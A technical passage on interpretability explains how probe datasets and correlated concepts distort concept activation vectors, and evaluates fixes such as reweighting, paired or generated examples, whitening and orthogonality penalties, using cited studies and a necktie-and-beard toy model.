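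Their explanation is that the two concepts share a negative set, and the model above shows how this could work. Against lesions without vessels, the two pattern vectors are $s + d$ and $s - d$. If $s$ and $d$ are perpendicular, the cosine between them is

$$\frac{\|s\|^2 - \|d\|^2}{\|s\|^2 + \|d\|^2} ,$$

which is 0.11 when $s$ is about 12% longer than $d$. Nicolson and colleagues used classifier vectors, so this is only a rough guide.

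Using the same negative photographs for two concepts would make their vectors similar even if the concepts had no shared meaning. Suppose neither concept has any effect on the activations, so that each pattern vector is the difference between two noisy means. If both vectors use the same negative photographs and all the sets are the same size, the noise from those photographs makes up half the variance of each vector, and the expected cosine is about 0.5. Using a different half of the "absent" images for each concept would remove this effect, so any remaining similarity would come from the presence of vessels.

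Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of medical vectors can give meaningful TCAV scores. This is hard to dispute for the vectors trained with random negatives, since some of those probes are barely more accurate than guessing. The case against the "absent" vectors is weaker. A vector that contrasts regular vessels with no vessels has a definite meaning, but its label is misleading. An analyst interested in regularity could contrast regular with irregular vessels, and one interested in presence could contrast lesions that have either kind of vessel with lesions that have none.

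#### Flipping the images

The "dark borders" vector, which leaned towards the top edge of the image, had a different fault. Nicolson and colleagues suspected that the probe dataset favoured borders there, so they flipped the images for all three shortcuts at random, horizontally and vertically, and trained the vectors again. Flipping is a way of closing a gap without new photographs, because a border at the top appears at the bottom in half of the copies. (It never moves to the sides.)

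All three shortcut probes became more accurate, and their TCAV scores were significant in more layers, but the conclusions hardly improved. The score for "ruler" was above the random level in one layer and below it in another, although the accuracy of the two probes differed by less than one percentage point. The researchers attributed the remaining imbalance in the "dark borders" weights to the network.

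The same idea extends to any change that leaves the concept intact. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest that probes for language models could be trained on text with spelling errors or altered capitalisation, or even on translations. They also warn that once a probe has been trained on any such change, its robustness to that change is no longer an independent test.

### The same concept from two datasets

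The best-known evidence that probe data matter predates the melanoma case. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one ResNet-18, which recognises 365 kinds of scene, using two image collections labelled for the same concepts, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). They learned CAVs from each collection for 32 concepts that appear in more than 1% of the images.

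The vectors detected their concepts well, with an average AUC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. Yet the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock".

Other kinds of explanation also changed with the dataset. One method uses a simple model to predict the network's output from the concepts present in each image. Its explanation of "hockey arena" used grandstands, goals, ice rinks and scoreboards with ADE20k, but playthings and roads with Pascal. Another method names individual neurons after the concepts they respond to. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different names from the two datasets. For example, the same neuron was named "pool table" with one and "horse" with the other.

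Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from what each collection contains. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images, so when the rest of Pascal supplies the negative examples for a concept, many of them contain dogs. The necktie-and-beard model also predicts a difference, since co-occurrence gaps vary between collections. But some of the difference must be noise. A concept in 1% of Pascal has about 60 positive images in the training portion, and noisy estimates of the same direction have low cosines with each other. Comparing vectors learned from separate halves of ADE20k would show how much of the difference is noise.

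Nicolson and colleagues have since shown that replacing only the negatives can change which concept vectors are similar to each other. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested the effect of set size by training probes on 10 to 250 images per set. With more images, classifier vectors became steadily more accurate, both on ordinary photographs and on those with replaced backgrounds. Pattern vectors were already good with few images and did not improve with more. The researchers attribute this to averaging, which gives a rare counterexample little influence. The average cosine between the pattern vectors of different concepts rose as the sets grew, which is consistent with the earlier explanation that noise hides overlap when there is little data.

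Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing a probe dataset whose distribution resembles that of the network's training data. This makes sense for explaining how the network behaves on the images it was built for, but it doesn't reduce entanglement and may increase it. If most men with neckties in the training data have beards, most men with neckties in a probe dataset with the same distribution will have them too. A sensible compromise is to use photographs of the same general kind as the training data but balance the concepts among them.

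### Subsampling and matching

Suppose an analyst has 500 photographs with a necktie and 500 without, all labeled for beards. Beards appear in 250 of the positives (50%) and 50 of the negatives (10%), a gap of 40 percentage points. The analyst can close the gap by choosing photographs from the four combinations of necktie and beard so that beards make up the same share of both sets.

Subsampling gives the positives and negatives the same share of beards by discarding photographs at random. Keeping 50 photographs of each combination leaves 100 positives and 100 negatives, with half of each group bearded, but discards 800 of the 1,000 photographs. The analyst can discard far fewer by keeping all 500 negatives, 10% of which are bearded, and matching that share in the positives. This keeps all 250 clean-shaven positives and 28 of the bearded ones, for a total of 278 positives.

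Matching pairs each positive photograph with a negative that resembles it in everything except the concept, for instance a man of similar age in a similar room. If not all of these properties are labeled, a computer can look for photographs with similar activations. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) builds approximate pairs this way. It takes equal numbers of embeddings (the lists of numbers a network gives to its inputs) for two values of a concept and finds the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance. This assumes that distance reflects similarity in the other concepts. Exact pairs are rare in images, because even a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3 also differ in style and stroke width.

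Pairing alone does not improve a pattern vector, because the average of the paired differences equals the difference between the two means however the analyst pairs the photographs. Matching helps only if the analyst selects the negatives from a larger pool and leaves out the unsuitable ones. A pool of 5,000 photographs without neckties would probably contain about 500 bearded men, enough to match all 250 bearded men in the positive set.

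### Reweighting

The analyst can weight the photographs instead of discarding some of them. A natural target share for beards is 30%, the average of the two observed shares. Each photograph's weight is the target share of its group divided by the observed share.

| Group | Photographs | Observed share of its set | Target share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necktie, beard | 250 | 50% | 30% | 0.6 |
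| Necktie, no beard | 250 | 50% | 70% | 1.4 |
| No necktie, beard | 50 | 10% | 30% | 3 |
| No necktie, no beard | 450 | 90% | 70% | 0.78 |

For a pattern vector, the analyst replaces the two means with weighted means. For a classifier vector, the weights multiply each photograph's contribution to the error the probe minimises. In both cases, the weighted share of beards is 30% in each set, so the gap is zero.

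The price is more noise, because a few heavily weighted photographs dominate the averages. The effective sample size expresses this as the number of equally weighted photographs that would give the same noise,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} .$$

The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 431 for the positives and 346 for the negatives. The noise variance of a pattern vector is proportional to the sum of $1/n_{\text{eff}}$ for the two sets, which allows a comparison with subsampling.

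| Procedure | Effective positives | Effective negatives | Gap for beards | Noise variance, relative to the original sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 500 | 500 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Reweighting to 30% | 431 | 346 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Subsampling to 10% | 278 | 500 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Subsampling to 50 per combination | 100 | 100 | 0 | 5 |

Reweighting therefore has little downside here. Closing the gap makes the pattern vector point along $u_1$, the network's direction for neckties. A classifier vector still tilts away from the beard direction if the network's directions for the two concepts overlap, because the gap does not cause that tilt.

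#### Where reweighting fails

Reweighting the training photographs has no effect on a probe that already fits them perfectly. If a least-squares probe has zero error on every photograph, multiplying the errors by 0.6 or 3 leaves them at zero, and the solution with the smallest coefficients stays the same. The widest-margin solution of an unpenalised logistic regression also stays the same, because the margin depends only on where the photographs lie. Reweighting would probably have done little for the probes of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, which all fitted their training photographs perfectly. The analyst would need an L2 penalty, fewer dimensions or a pattern vector for the weights to matter.

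A missing combination is harder to fix. If all 500 men with neckties have beards, the weight for clean-shaven positives is 70% divided by zero. If one of the 500 is clean-shaven, the weight can be computed, but his photograph gets a weight of 350, which is 70% of the total for its set. The effective sample size is then about 2, and the vector mostly reflects the peculiarities of one man. Subsampling and matching also fail when a combination is missing, because neither can select photographs that do not exist.

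Reweighting also corrects only for labelled concepts. Suppose men appear in 90% of the necktie photographs and half of the others, but gender isn't labelled. The gap for "man" is 0.4. Everyone with a beard is a man, so reweighting by beards also changes the share of men to 86% of the positives and 61% of the negatives. This leaves a gap of 0.25, and the vector still encodes "man" even though the gap for beards is zero.

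Reweighting the examples to close the gap for one concept can create a gap for another. Suppose 80% of the bearded men without neckties stood outdoors, compared with 20% of the other people without neckties. If the bearded men are 10% of the negatives, 26% of the negatives are outdoor scenes. If 26% of the positives are also outdoor scenes, among people both with and without beards, the original sets have no gap for "outdoors". Reweighting the bearded men to 30% of the negatives raises the outdoor share of the negatives to 38%, so the corrected necktie vector tilts towards indoor scenes. An analyst who reweights should therefore recompute the gaps for every other available label.

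### Hard negatives

When the available photographs lack a combination, the analyst has to find new ones. Hard negatives are photographs that lack the concept but contain what usually accompanies it, such as bearded men without neckties, or roads without cars. In the example with 500 positives and 500 negatives, adding 400 photographs of bearded men without neckties would raise the share of beards in the negative set to half, the same as in the positive set.

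Adding too many negatives with beards reverses the error. If half the positives and all the negatives showed beards, the gap in beard frequency would be 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the necktie vector would point away from beards.

Hard negative mining, which collects hard negatives from a probe's own mistakes, is another option. The analyst trains an ordinary probe, runs it on many photographs without the concept, adds the false positives to the negative set and trains again. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose hard negative mining and targeted augmentation as future work. They suggest that hard negative mining might work better than their own attempt to subtract the false-positive vector from the finished CAV.

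Adding false positives to the negative set can weaken the vector, as the earlier analysis implies. For a clean vector with 81% accuracy, the false positives lie on average 0.81 of the way from the negatives to the positives. If they made up the whole negative set, the pattern vector would keep only 0.19 of its length along the true direction, while the noise stayed about the same. If they made up half of it, the vector would keep about 0.6. The analyst should look through the false positives and add those that share a recognisable second concept, such as the sky that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues saw in the false positives for "building". False positives with nothing visible in common are probably noise, and adding them only weakens the vector.

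Hard negatives alone cannot make up for gaps in the positive set. If every positive example of a necktie shows a bearded man, the analyst also needs images of clean-shaven men with neckties.

### Pairs that differ only in the concept

These corrections balance only the concepts the analyst knows about, but pairs of inputs that differ only in the target concept balance the unknown ones too. For example, the analyst can pair a photograph of a man wearing a necktie with a copy edited to remove it. The man's beard, his age and the room are the same in both, so their effects cancel when the analyst subtracts the copy's activations from the original's. In the notation of the earlier model, the difference is $u_1$ plus whatever the editing changed. Most of the noise also cancels, so the analyst needs fewer photographs.

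#### Pairs of sentences

Such pairs are easier to make in text, where a writer can change one property and keep the rest. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026), which learns directions for chosen features in language models, defines a feature entirely by what differs between the two sides of a contrast. It distinguishes a pairwise contrast, which sets one class against another, from a one-sided contrast, which sets a class against any valid alternative. Using irregular vessels as the negatives gives a pairwise contrast, while using a mixed negative set gives a one-sided contrast.

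Researchers now generate such pairs with language models. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) uses 240 pairs, 40 for each of six moral categories. Each pairs a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, sentence structure and topic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 1,200 candidates from handwritten examples. Filters then rejected pairs in which one sentence was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, checked the similarity of the two sentences, searched for telltale keywords and removed duplicates. Finally, a language model judged whether the neutral sentences were good enough.

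Automatic filters can miss serious errors. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) reports a human check of another collection, in which 31 people gave 540 usable ratings of pairs for 17 concepts. Fourteen of the concepts passed, with at least 76% validation, but only 66% of the individual pairs were clean. None of the ten rated pairs for "moral valence" was clean, because they set a moral passage against an immoral one and both express moral valence. The pairs still gave a stable direction that affected the model's behaviour, but it encoded the difference between moral and immoral passages instead of the presence of a moral judgement.

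In the blood vessel example, this corresponds to giving the vector $2d$ the label for $s$. A probe separates such pairs perfectly, so its accuracy doesn't reveal the mistake, and the paper concludes that only human checking can catch it.

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) uses the same pairs, which had been filtered to keep only those where several models agreed on the concept label. Even so, about 72% of the original pairs for "exfiltration" (smuggling data out of a system) had their positive and negative labels swapped. If the swapped pairs are otherwise like the rest, they outweigh the correct pairs, and the pattern vector becomes −0.44 times the correct one, so it points in the opposite direction. The paper also describes a more direct test, using examples written by people and controls in the same style, but leaves it for future work.

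#### Generated images

Image generators can produce whole probe datasets from a prompt. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), a method that measures how much a concept contributes to a prediction and where it appears, used one to create images for six concepts, including "sky", "arches" and "pews". Each prompt was just the concept's name, and the researchers had to remove flawed images by hand.

Two related studies, from 2025 and 2026, tested whether generated images give the same vectors as photographs. Campi, De Santis and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Synthetic Concept Activation Vectors via Generative Models*, discarded flawed images automatically and got the best results for simple concepts such as textures. Tuning the generator on a few real images often helped a great deal. Campi and colleagues report that it raised the cosine between the vectors from generated and real images from 0.32 to 0.93 for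 "pen" and from 0.62 to 0.86 for "grass", but only from 0.52 to 0.54 for "cast iron".

Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, tested three newer generators without any tuning. They used 3,860 real images and, for each of 41 concepts, 200 images from each generator, and learned concept vectors in four image classifiers. The average cosine similarity between vectors learned from generated images and those learned from real images was 0.54 for Flux 1.1 and GPT-Image-1, and 0.59 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. The similarity varied by concept, from 0.71 to 0.87 for "honeycombed" and from 0.16 to 0.31 for "cast iron".

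Vectors from separate batches of generated images were more similar to each other than vectors from separate batches of photographs were, which suggests that the generators produce less variety. The vectors from generated images also gave significantly different importance scores for the classes than those from photographs, although the average difference was small, about 0.04.

The averages may overstate how well the generators perform, because the generated and real vectors in each comparison used the same negative images, and shared negatives raise the cosine between any two vectors.

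But agreement with vectors learned from real photographs is a doubtful measure of entanglement. If the real photographs of pens all show paper, the real vector also encodes paper, and a generator tuned on those photographs will reproduce the paper and match the real vector closely. A generator that drew pens on beaches and in pockets would match it less closely but give a vector less entangled with paper. Neither study tests its vectors on the labels of a second concept, so a cosine of 0.54 could reflect poor images, images better than the real ones, or both.

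The prompt used to generate example images affects which settings appear with the concept. Astolfi and colleagues asked for objects "in action" and in their "natural setting", with few background distractions. For a horse, that prompt is likely to produce a pasture. Naming a different setting in each prompt, and using the same list of settings for the negative examples, would break the link between horse and pasture.

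If the positives are generated images, the negatives should come from the same generator. If the negatives are photographs, every positive has the generator's style and no negative does. The concept "generated image" then has a frequency of 1 in the positives and 0 in the negatives, and no reweighting can close that gap.

#### Edited images

Editing real photographs comes closest to producing true pairs. Astolfi and colleagues asked GPT-Image-1 to remove a concept from photographs of a class, such as grass from pictures of golf balls, and keep everything else as similar as possible. They used the edited images to test explanations and did not learn vectors from them.

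The classifiers' confidence in the class tended to fall most where the importance of the removed concept fell most, with a rank correlation of 0.66. This indicates that the edits usually removed something the network relied on. The importance fell by 0.031 on average when the vector came from real images and by about half as much when it came from generated ones. The correlation does not rule out that the edits also changed other things, which was hardly avoidable for some concepts. For example, removing the spherical shape from a golf ball leaves something that is barely a golf ball.

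Editing also leaves traces. If the analyst always removes the necktie, all of the negatives are edited and none of the positives are, so the vector may encode retouching. The analyst can avoid this imbalance by removing neckties in half of the pairs and adding them to people who wore none in the other half, so that both sets contain the same number of edited photographs. Adding a necktie leaves different marks from removing one, so some difference may remain. The analyst can measure it on pairs in which the editor redraws the collar but leaves the necktie unchanged.

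## Constraining the probe and penalising overlap between vectors

When better examples aren't available, an analyst can still restrict the directions the probe can learn. With 50 photographs in each set and 100,352 activations, a huge number of directions separate the two sets perfectly, and many of them rely on the pasture rather than the horse. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested several constraints meant to favour the horse. Other researchers train many vectors together and penalise overlap between them, or rebuild a layer of the network so that each concept has its own axis.

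### Equal weights across positions

The usual probe gives each channel a separate weight at each of the 49 grid positions, so it has to learn about a wheel in the lower left corner and a wheel in the lower right corner separately. The first constraint is to use a single weight $\alpha_c$ for channel $c$ at every position. The output then depends only on each channel's total over the grid:

$$v \cdot a = \sum_c \alpha_c s_c , \qquad s_c = \sum_{i,j} a_{cij} .$$

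This leaves 2,048 weights to learn instead of 100,352. A pattern vector does not need retraining, because averaging the finished vector over the positions gives the same result.

The necktie model predicts a large benefit because the effective noise variance, $\sigma^2 m/n$, grows with the number of dimensions $m$. If the concept is equally likely to appear at every position, and the noise at different positions is independent, sharing the weights divides $m$ by 49 and changes nothing else. The measured benefit was much smaller. Accuracy rose from 0.829 to 0.848, and hard accuracy (accuracy on photographs with replaced backgrounds) rose from 0.551 to 0.571. One likely reason is that neighbouring positions late in a network depend on much the same part of the photograph, so their noise is far from independent.

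The TCAV scores for "dog" also became more sensible. Scores for classes unrelated to dogs moved closer to 0.5, and the false rise for primates shrank.

Sharing weights across the image suits objects, which can appear anywhere, but not concepts defined by their position. A shared-weight vector for "dark borders" could not give the top edge more weight than the other edges, but it would respond as strongly to a dark patch in the middle of the image as to a dark border.

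### Training against the object's outline

When the outline of the object is known, the analyst can require the probe to find the object as well as detect it. Let $\phi_{ij} = \sum_c v_{cij}\, a_{cij}$ be the part of the probe's output that comes from position $(i,j)$. Let $m_{ij}$ be 1 where the object covers that position and 0 elsewhere. A segmentation probe turns each $\phi_{ij}$ into a probability $q_{ij} = 1/(1 + e^{-\phi_{ij}})$ and minimises the average over all photographs and positions of

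$$-\left[\, m_{ij} \log q_{ij} + (1 - m_{ij}) \log (1 - q_{ij}) \,\right] .$$

Once the horse in each photograph is outlined, the grass around it counts as a negative example, so the analyst does not have to collect these hard negatives separately.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also combined the two kinds of training. A mixed vector is the average of the classifier vector and the segmentation vector. A joint vector comes from a single probe that minimises both losses, weighting the classification loss 0.99 and the segmentation loss 0.01. The table gives averages over five repetitions with 50 photographs per set. The segmentation score is the share of the positive evidence that falls inside the object's outline.

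| Probe | Accuracy, separate weights | Accuracy, shared weights | Hard accuracy, separate weights | Hard accuracy, shared weights | Segmentation score, separate weights | Segmentation score, shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.829 | 0.848 | 0.551 | 0.571 | 0.161 | 0.186 |
| Pattern | 0.804 | 0.823 | 0.535 | 0.539 | 0.143 | 0.155 |
| Segmentation | 0.633 | 0.728 | 0.590 | 0.607 | 0.231 | 0.225 |
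| Mixed | 0.831 | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.586 | 0.193 | 0.205 |
| Joint | 0.815 | 0.821 | 0.544 | 0.547 | 0.147 | 0.152 |

The segmentation probe has the best hard accuracy but detects poorly on ordinary photographs, especially with separate weights for each position. Separate weights split its loss into 49 independent problems, one per position, each with 2,048 weights to learn from only 100 examples. With shared weights, all 4,900 positions train the same 2,048 weights, and accuracy rises by almost 10 points.

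The mixed vector with shared weights is the best compromise. It is as accurate as the shared-weight classifier on ordinary photographs, and its hard accuracy is 1.5 points higher. The joint probe did no better than the classifier on any of the three measures, and the researchers found it difficult to optimise reliably.

Outlines help only against concepts that lie elsewhere in the photograph, so they could separate neckties from beards but not red from triangles. They can also introduce new entanglement. For "car", the classifier vector responded more strongly to wheels, while the segmentation vector responded more strongly to shiny metal, which covers more of the outlined area. The segmentation vector may well also respond to other shiny metal objects, such as a kettle.

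### Why pattern vectors gain little from more data

Pattern vectors have the lowest hard accuracy in the table, and adding photographs barely improves it, because a rare counterexample has little effect on an average. In an example from Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, a spurious feature appears in 99 of 100 positive photographs, and the one photograph without it weakens the feature in the vector by only 1%. A classifier, by contrast, can use that photograph to move its boundary.

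In the necktie model, with 2,048 dimensions and a noise variance of 0.01, increasing the number of photographs from 100 to 500 reduces the beard part of the classifier vector from 22% to 8% of the necktie part. The beard part of the pattern vector stays at 40%.

### Whitening the activations first

Without outlines, an analyst can still change which directions the probe relies on. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) showed in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* that a widest-margin classifier is biased towards directions along which the activations vary a lot, because a small weight is enough to separate the examples. An L2 penalty creates the same bias. Whitening removes it by centring the activations and transforming them so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1 in every direction.

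With a least-squares probe and a noise variance of 0.01, an L2 penalty of 1 raises the beard part of the necktie vector from 2% to 34% of the necktie part. After whitening, the same penalty shortens the weight vector without changing its direction, so the beard part stays at 2%.

Holstege and colleagues tested this on networks they had fine-tuned on data with known spurious correlations. On Waterbirds, whitening raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background by 13.5 percentage points. It also helped with hair colour in CelebA, where the spurious attribute is gender. On MultiNLI, a language task where negation words are the spurious cue, whitening made no statistically significant difference. The researchers suggest that negation words may not be a high-variance feature, and that the task may partly depend on them.

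Whitening needs no labels for the second concept, so it is useful when nobody knows what that concept is. It relies on the unwanted concept varying more than the target. If the target is neckties, and they change the activations strongly while beards change them only slightly, the preference for high variance was helping, and whitening removes it. The result is also still a filter, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a step along the vector.

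### Subtracting a vector

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also subtracted the false-positive vector from finished vectors for concepts other than cars. For most concepts they inspected, including "palm tree" and "television", synthetic images for the repaired vector showed the concept more clearly.

The subtraction can also remove too much, because the false-positive vector probably contains part of the concept itself. Suppose the necktie vector is $u_1 + 0.4\,u_2$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are perpendicular directions for neckties and beards. If the false-positive vector points along $u_2$, the subtraction leaves exactly $u_1$. If it points along $u_1 + u_2$, the subtraction leaves a vector along $u_1 - u_2$, which encodes the absence of a beard as strongly as the presence of a necktie.

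The researchers suggest subtracting several vectors in turn, as in the Gram–Schmidt process. This process removes from each vector in a list its components along the earlier ones, so that all the vectors end up perpendicular to each other.

### A penalty on overlap

Erogullari and colleagues train the vectors for many concepts together. Let $V$ be the matrix whose rows are the $n$ unit-length CAVs. The entries of $VV^\top$ are then the cosine similarities between them, and the loss is

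$$L = L_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\, \| VV^\top - I \|_F^2 ,$$

where $L_{\text{CAV}}$ is the usual loss for pattern vectors and the second term adds up the squares of all the entries of $VV^\top - I$. Each pair of concepts contributes twice its squared cosine. The necktie and beard vectors from the earlier example, with a cosine of 0.73, add 1.07 to the penalty, while a pair with a cosine of 0.1 adds only 0.02.

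The weight $\alpha$ controls how strongly training penalises overlap between the vectors. When $\alpha$ is zero, the vectors are ordinary pattern vectors. When it is extremely large, they are likely to be perpendicular but have little to do with the concepts. Training can start from random vectors or from finished pattern vectors. Starting from pattern vectors makes training converge faster but requires a more careful choice of $\alpha$.

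A second weight, $\beta$, multiplies the entries for chosen pairs before squaring. Setting it above 1 pushes those pairs apart more strongly, and setting it below 1 tolerates more overlap between them, which would suit concepts such as "sky" and "blue". The squaring applies to $\beta$ too, so the value of 100 used in one experiment makes the penalty on the chosen pairs 10,000 times as heavy as on the others.

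They guard against overcorrection by monitoring each vector's AUROC (also called AUC) on its own concept. Training can stop when the average AUROC falls too low or when any concept's AUROC drops by more than a set limit. The second rule is safer, since an average over 40 concepts can stay high even if the AUROC for one falls sharply.

#### CelebA and FunnyBirds

The researchers applied the penalty to the 40 attributes in CelebA and to FunnyBirds, where they controlled the correlation between beaks and tails. They generated 50 classes of cartoon bird, in which 70% of the birds with a given beak had one particular tail and 15% had each of the other two. For both datasets, they took vectors from the last convolutional layer of a VGG16 and a ResNet18 and trained these vectors for a further 300 epochs, with $\alpha$ set to 0.01 or 0.1.

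In all four cases the vectors became perpendicular or nearly so, and AUROC changed little. In most cases AUROC first rose, then gradually fell and settled slightly below its starting value. Erogullari and colleagues attribute the rise to joint training, which they think makes better use of the activation space.

The necktie model produces the same curve for a simpler reason. A pattern vector with a gap of 0.4 tilts further towards beards than the best detector does, so the penalty first turns it towards the best detector and then past it. With perpendicular directions and a noise variance of 0.25, the AUROC for neckties rises from 0.927 to 0.930 and then falls to 0.918.

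The researchers also trained vectors for the VGG16 on CelebA from random starting points, with values of $\alpha$ from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{10}$. Perpendicularity increased with $\alpha$ and then levelled off. AUROC was slightly higher than for the unpenalised vectors when $\alpha$ was small, and dropped sharply when it was large. Values between $10^{-4}$ and 1 gave both high AUROC and nearly perpendicular vectors. This wide range makes the method easy to tune, at least on this dataset.

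The averages don't show how much the concepts differed. In the VGG16, "pale skin" gained the most AUROC, "young" lost the most and "black hair" hardly changed, although all 40 vectors became closer to perpendicular to the rest. AUROC rose for some attributes and fell for others in both the block associated with women and the block associated with men.

The loss for "young" is expected if some overlap is correct. CelebA also labels grey hair, baldness, receding hairlines and double chins, so a vector for youth that is perpendicular to all of these can no longer use several visible signs of age.

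### When the true directions are not perpendicular

The penalty is appropriate only if the network represents the concepts along perpendicular directions, which researchers often take for granted. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), for example, aims for a shortcut vector perpendicular to the directions of all task-relevant concepts.

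Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) give theoretical support for the premise in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. They studied probes trained on only some combinations of yes-or-no concepts, and assumed that the probes recognise every other combination and give the same probabilities whichever permitted subset they were trained on. They proved that the activations must then be a sum of one part per concept, with perpendicular directions for different concepts.

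Concept directions in real networks are nearly orthogonal, but not exactly. In the image encoders CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, Uselis and colleagues measured an average similarity of about 0.09 to 0.12 between the directions of different concepts, against 0.32 in an untrained encoder. A cosine of 0.12 corresponds to 83 degrees. But three of their datasets vary properties such as shape, size and position over a grid of combinations, and these properties are less related than concepts such as beard and moustache. Prieto and colleagues found overlapping directions for words that occur together. The theorem also doesn't constrain the directions for values of a single concept, such as red and blue.

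Suppose the true directions for neckties and beards are 60 degrees apart and the analyst has found both exactly. Gram–Schmidt keeps the first vector and turns the second 30 degrees away from its true direction. Symmetric orthogonalisation, which finds the set of perpendicular vectors closest to the originals, turns each by 15 degrees. A strong overlap penalty that treats both concepts alike also turns each by 15 degrees.

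| Method | Necktie vector | Beard vector |
|---|---|---|
| True directions | $u_1$ | $u_2$ |
| Symmetric orthogonalisation | $1.12\,u_1 - 0.30\,u_2$ | $1.12\,u_2 - 0.30\,u_1$ |
| Gram–Schmidt, necktie first | $u_1$ | $1.15\,u_2 - 0.58\,u_1$ |

A step along the symmetric necktie vector adds necktie and removes about a quarter as much beard. So, as with the noise-free classifier vector, neckties would get a TCAV score of 0 for a class that depends only on beards. A beard also raises the vector's own score by 0.26, compared with 0.97 for a necktie, so the vector doesn't detect neckties cleanly either.

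The error grows with the number of related concepts. If ten directions are each 60 degrees from the others, symmetric orthogonalisation rotates each one by 29 degrees. With 40 such directions, it rotates each one by 37 degrees. Gram–Schmidt leaves the first of the ten unchanged and rotates the tenth by 42 degrees, so the order of the list determines which concepts have the largest errors.

That can be an advantage when one concept matters more than the rest. A cosine penalty treats the two concepts in a pair the same way, but entanglement can be asymmetric. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) illustrates this asymmetry with gender, which has two classes, and profession, which has 28.

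Work on a related problem provides some evidence for the symmetric method. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) removed correlations between input features before applying explanation methods to a classifier. Symmetric orthogonalisation was among the methods that nearly restored the results for uncorrelated data, while Cholesky whitening, which handles the features one after another, did less well. The benefit was not consistent across explanation methods.

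#### Whether AUROC reveals the damage

Early stopping is a safeguard only if AUROC falls when a vector turns away from its concept. This can be checked in the necktie model, where the true directions are known. The table starts from the pattern vectors for the usual photographs (beards in half of the positives and a tenth of the negatives, noise variance 0.25) and turns both by the same angle until they are perpendicular.

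| | True directions perpendicular | True directions 60 degrees apart |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the necktie vector before | 22° towards beards | 16° towards beards |
| Error of the necktie vector after | 2° away from beards | 16° away from beards |
| AUROC before | 0.927 | 0.934 |
| AUROC after | 0.918 | 0.929 |

The penalty almost completely corrects the vector when the true directions are perpendicular, but when they are 60 degrees apart it replaces one error with another of the same size. AUROC falls by less than 0.01 in both cases, and slightly more where the penalty helped, so an analyst could not tell the two cases apart from AUROC alone.

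Balancing the test photographs does not solve this. If beards appear in half the photographs in each test set, the penalised vector in the 60-degree case still scores higher than the true direction, with an AUROC of 0.907 against 0.897. This is because AUROC measures how well a vector detects neckties, and the vector that detects them best is tilted away from the beard direction. Pairs of photographs that differ only in the necktie give better evidence, because the analyst can compare their average difference in activations with the vector before and after the penalty.

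### How much the penalty constrains

The activation space has far more dimensions than there are concepts. Erogullari and colleagues consider this an advantage because it leaves room for all the vectors to be perpendicular. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues think it makes the penalty weak, because requiring a few vectors to be perpendicular then hardly restricts their directions. They expect the penalty to have little effect unless it covers many vectors at once.

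Each view fits the vectors its proponents worked with. Pattern vectors for related face attributes overlap heavily, so the penalty has much to reduce. The classifier vectors for 148 kinds of object had an average cosine of only 0.086, and a pair with that cosine adds about 0.015 to the penalty.

The penalty can also fall without the vectors becoming less entangled. If two vectors have a cosine of 0.73, adding a random component of equal length to each lowers the cosine to 0.37, but the ratio of beard to necktie in each vector stays the same. AUROC doesn't change either if the activations hardly vary along the added directions. The pattern loss discourages such additions, so this is mainly a danger when $\alpha$ is too high or when the penalty is used with a different loss.

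These methods can also miss concepts that nobody listed. Suppose the vectors for "countertop" and "toilet" each combine a direction for the object with an equal amount of a shared "indoors" direction, and these three directions are perpendicular to each other. The two vectors then have a cosine of 0.5. Symmetric orthogonalisation makes them perpendicular, but only reduces each vector's cosine with "indoors" from 0.71 to 0.58. Each vector also gains a negative component for the other object.

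Perpendicular vectors don't guarantee uncorrelated scores either. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) trained a detector of generated images with eight output dimensions. Penalising overlap between the weights reduced the measured overlap from 2.25 without the penalty to 0.00, but the corresponding measure for the activations along those weights was still 2.64. Directly penalising overlap between the activations reduced that measure to 0.43. Perpendicular vectors and uncorrelated scores coincide only when the activations have the same variance in every direction, which whitening achieves.

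### Concept whitening

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, build this property into the network. They replace one of its batch-normalisation layers, which rescale activations during training, with a module that computes

$$\hat{a} = Q^\top W (a - \mu) , \qquad W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1} ,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the activations and $\Sigma$ their covariance. The matrix $W$ whitens the activations. Whitened activations stay white under any rotation, so the rotation $Q$ is free, and the module uses it to assign axes to concepts. It chooses the $Q$ that makes the examples of each concept score as high as possible, on average, along that concept's own axis.

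The network trains on its ordinary classification task, and after every 20 batches the module adjusts $Q$ using the concept examples. These came from MS COCO, a collection of photographs with labelled objects. The researchers cropped each photograph to the object's bounding box, which removed much of the background.

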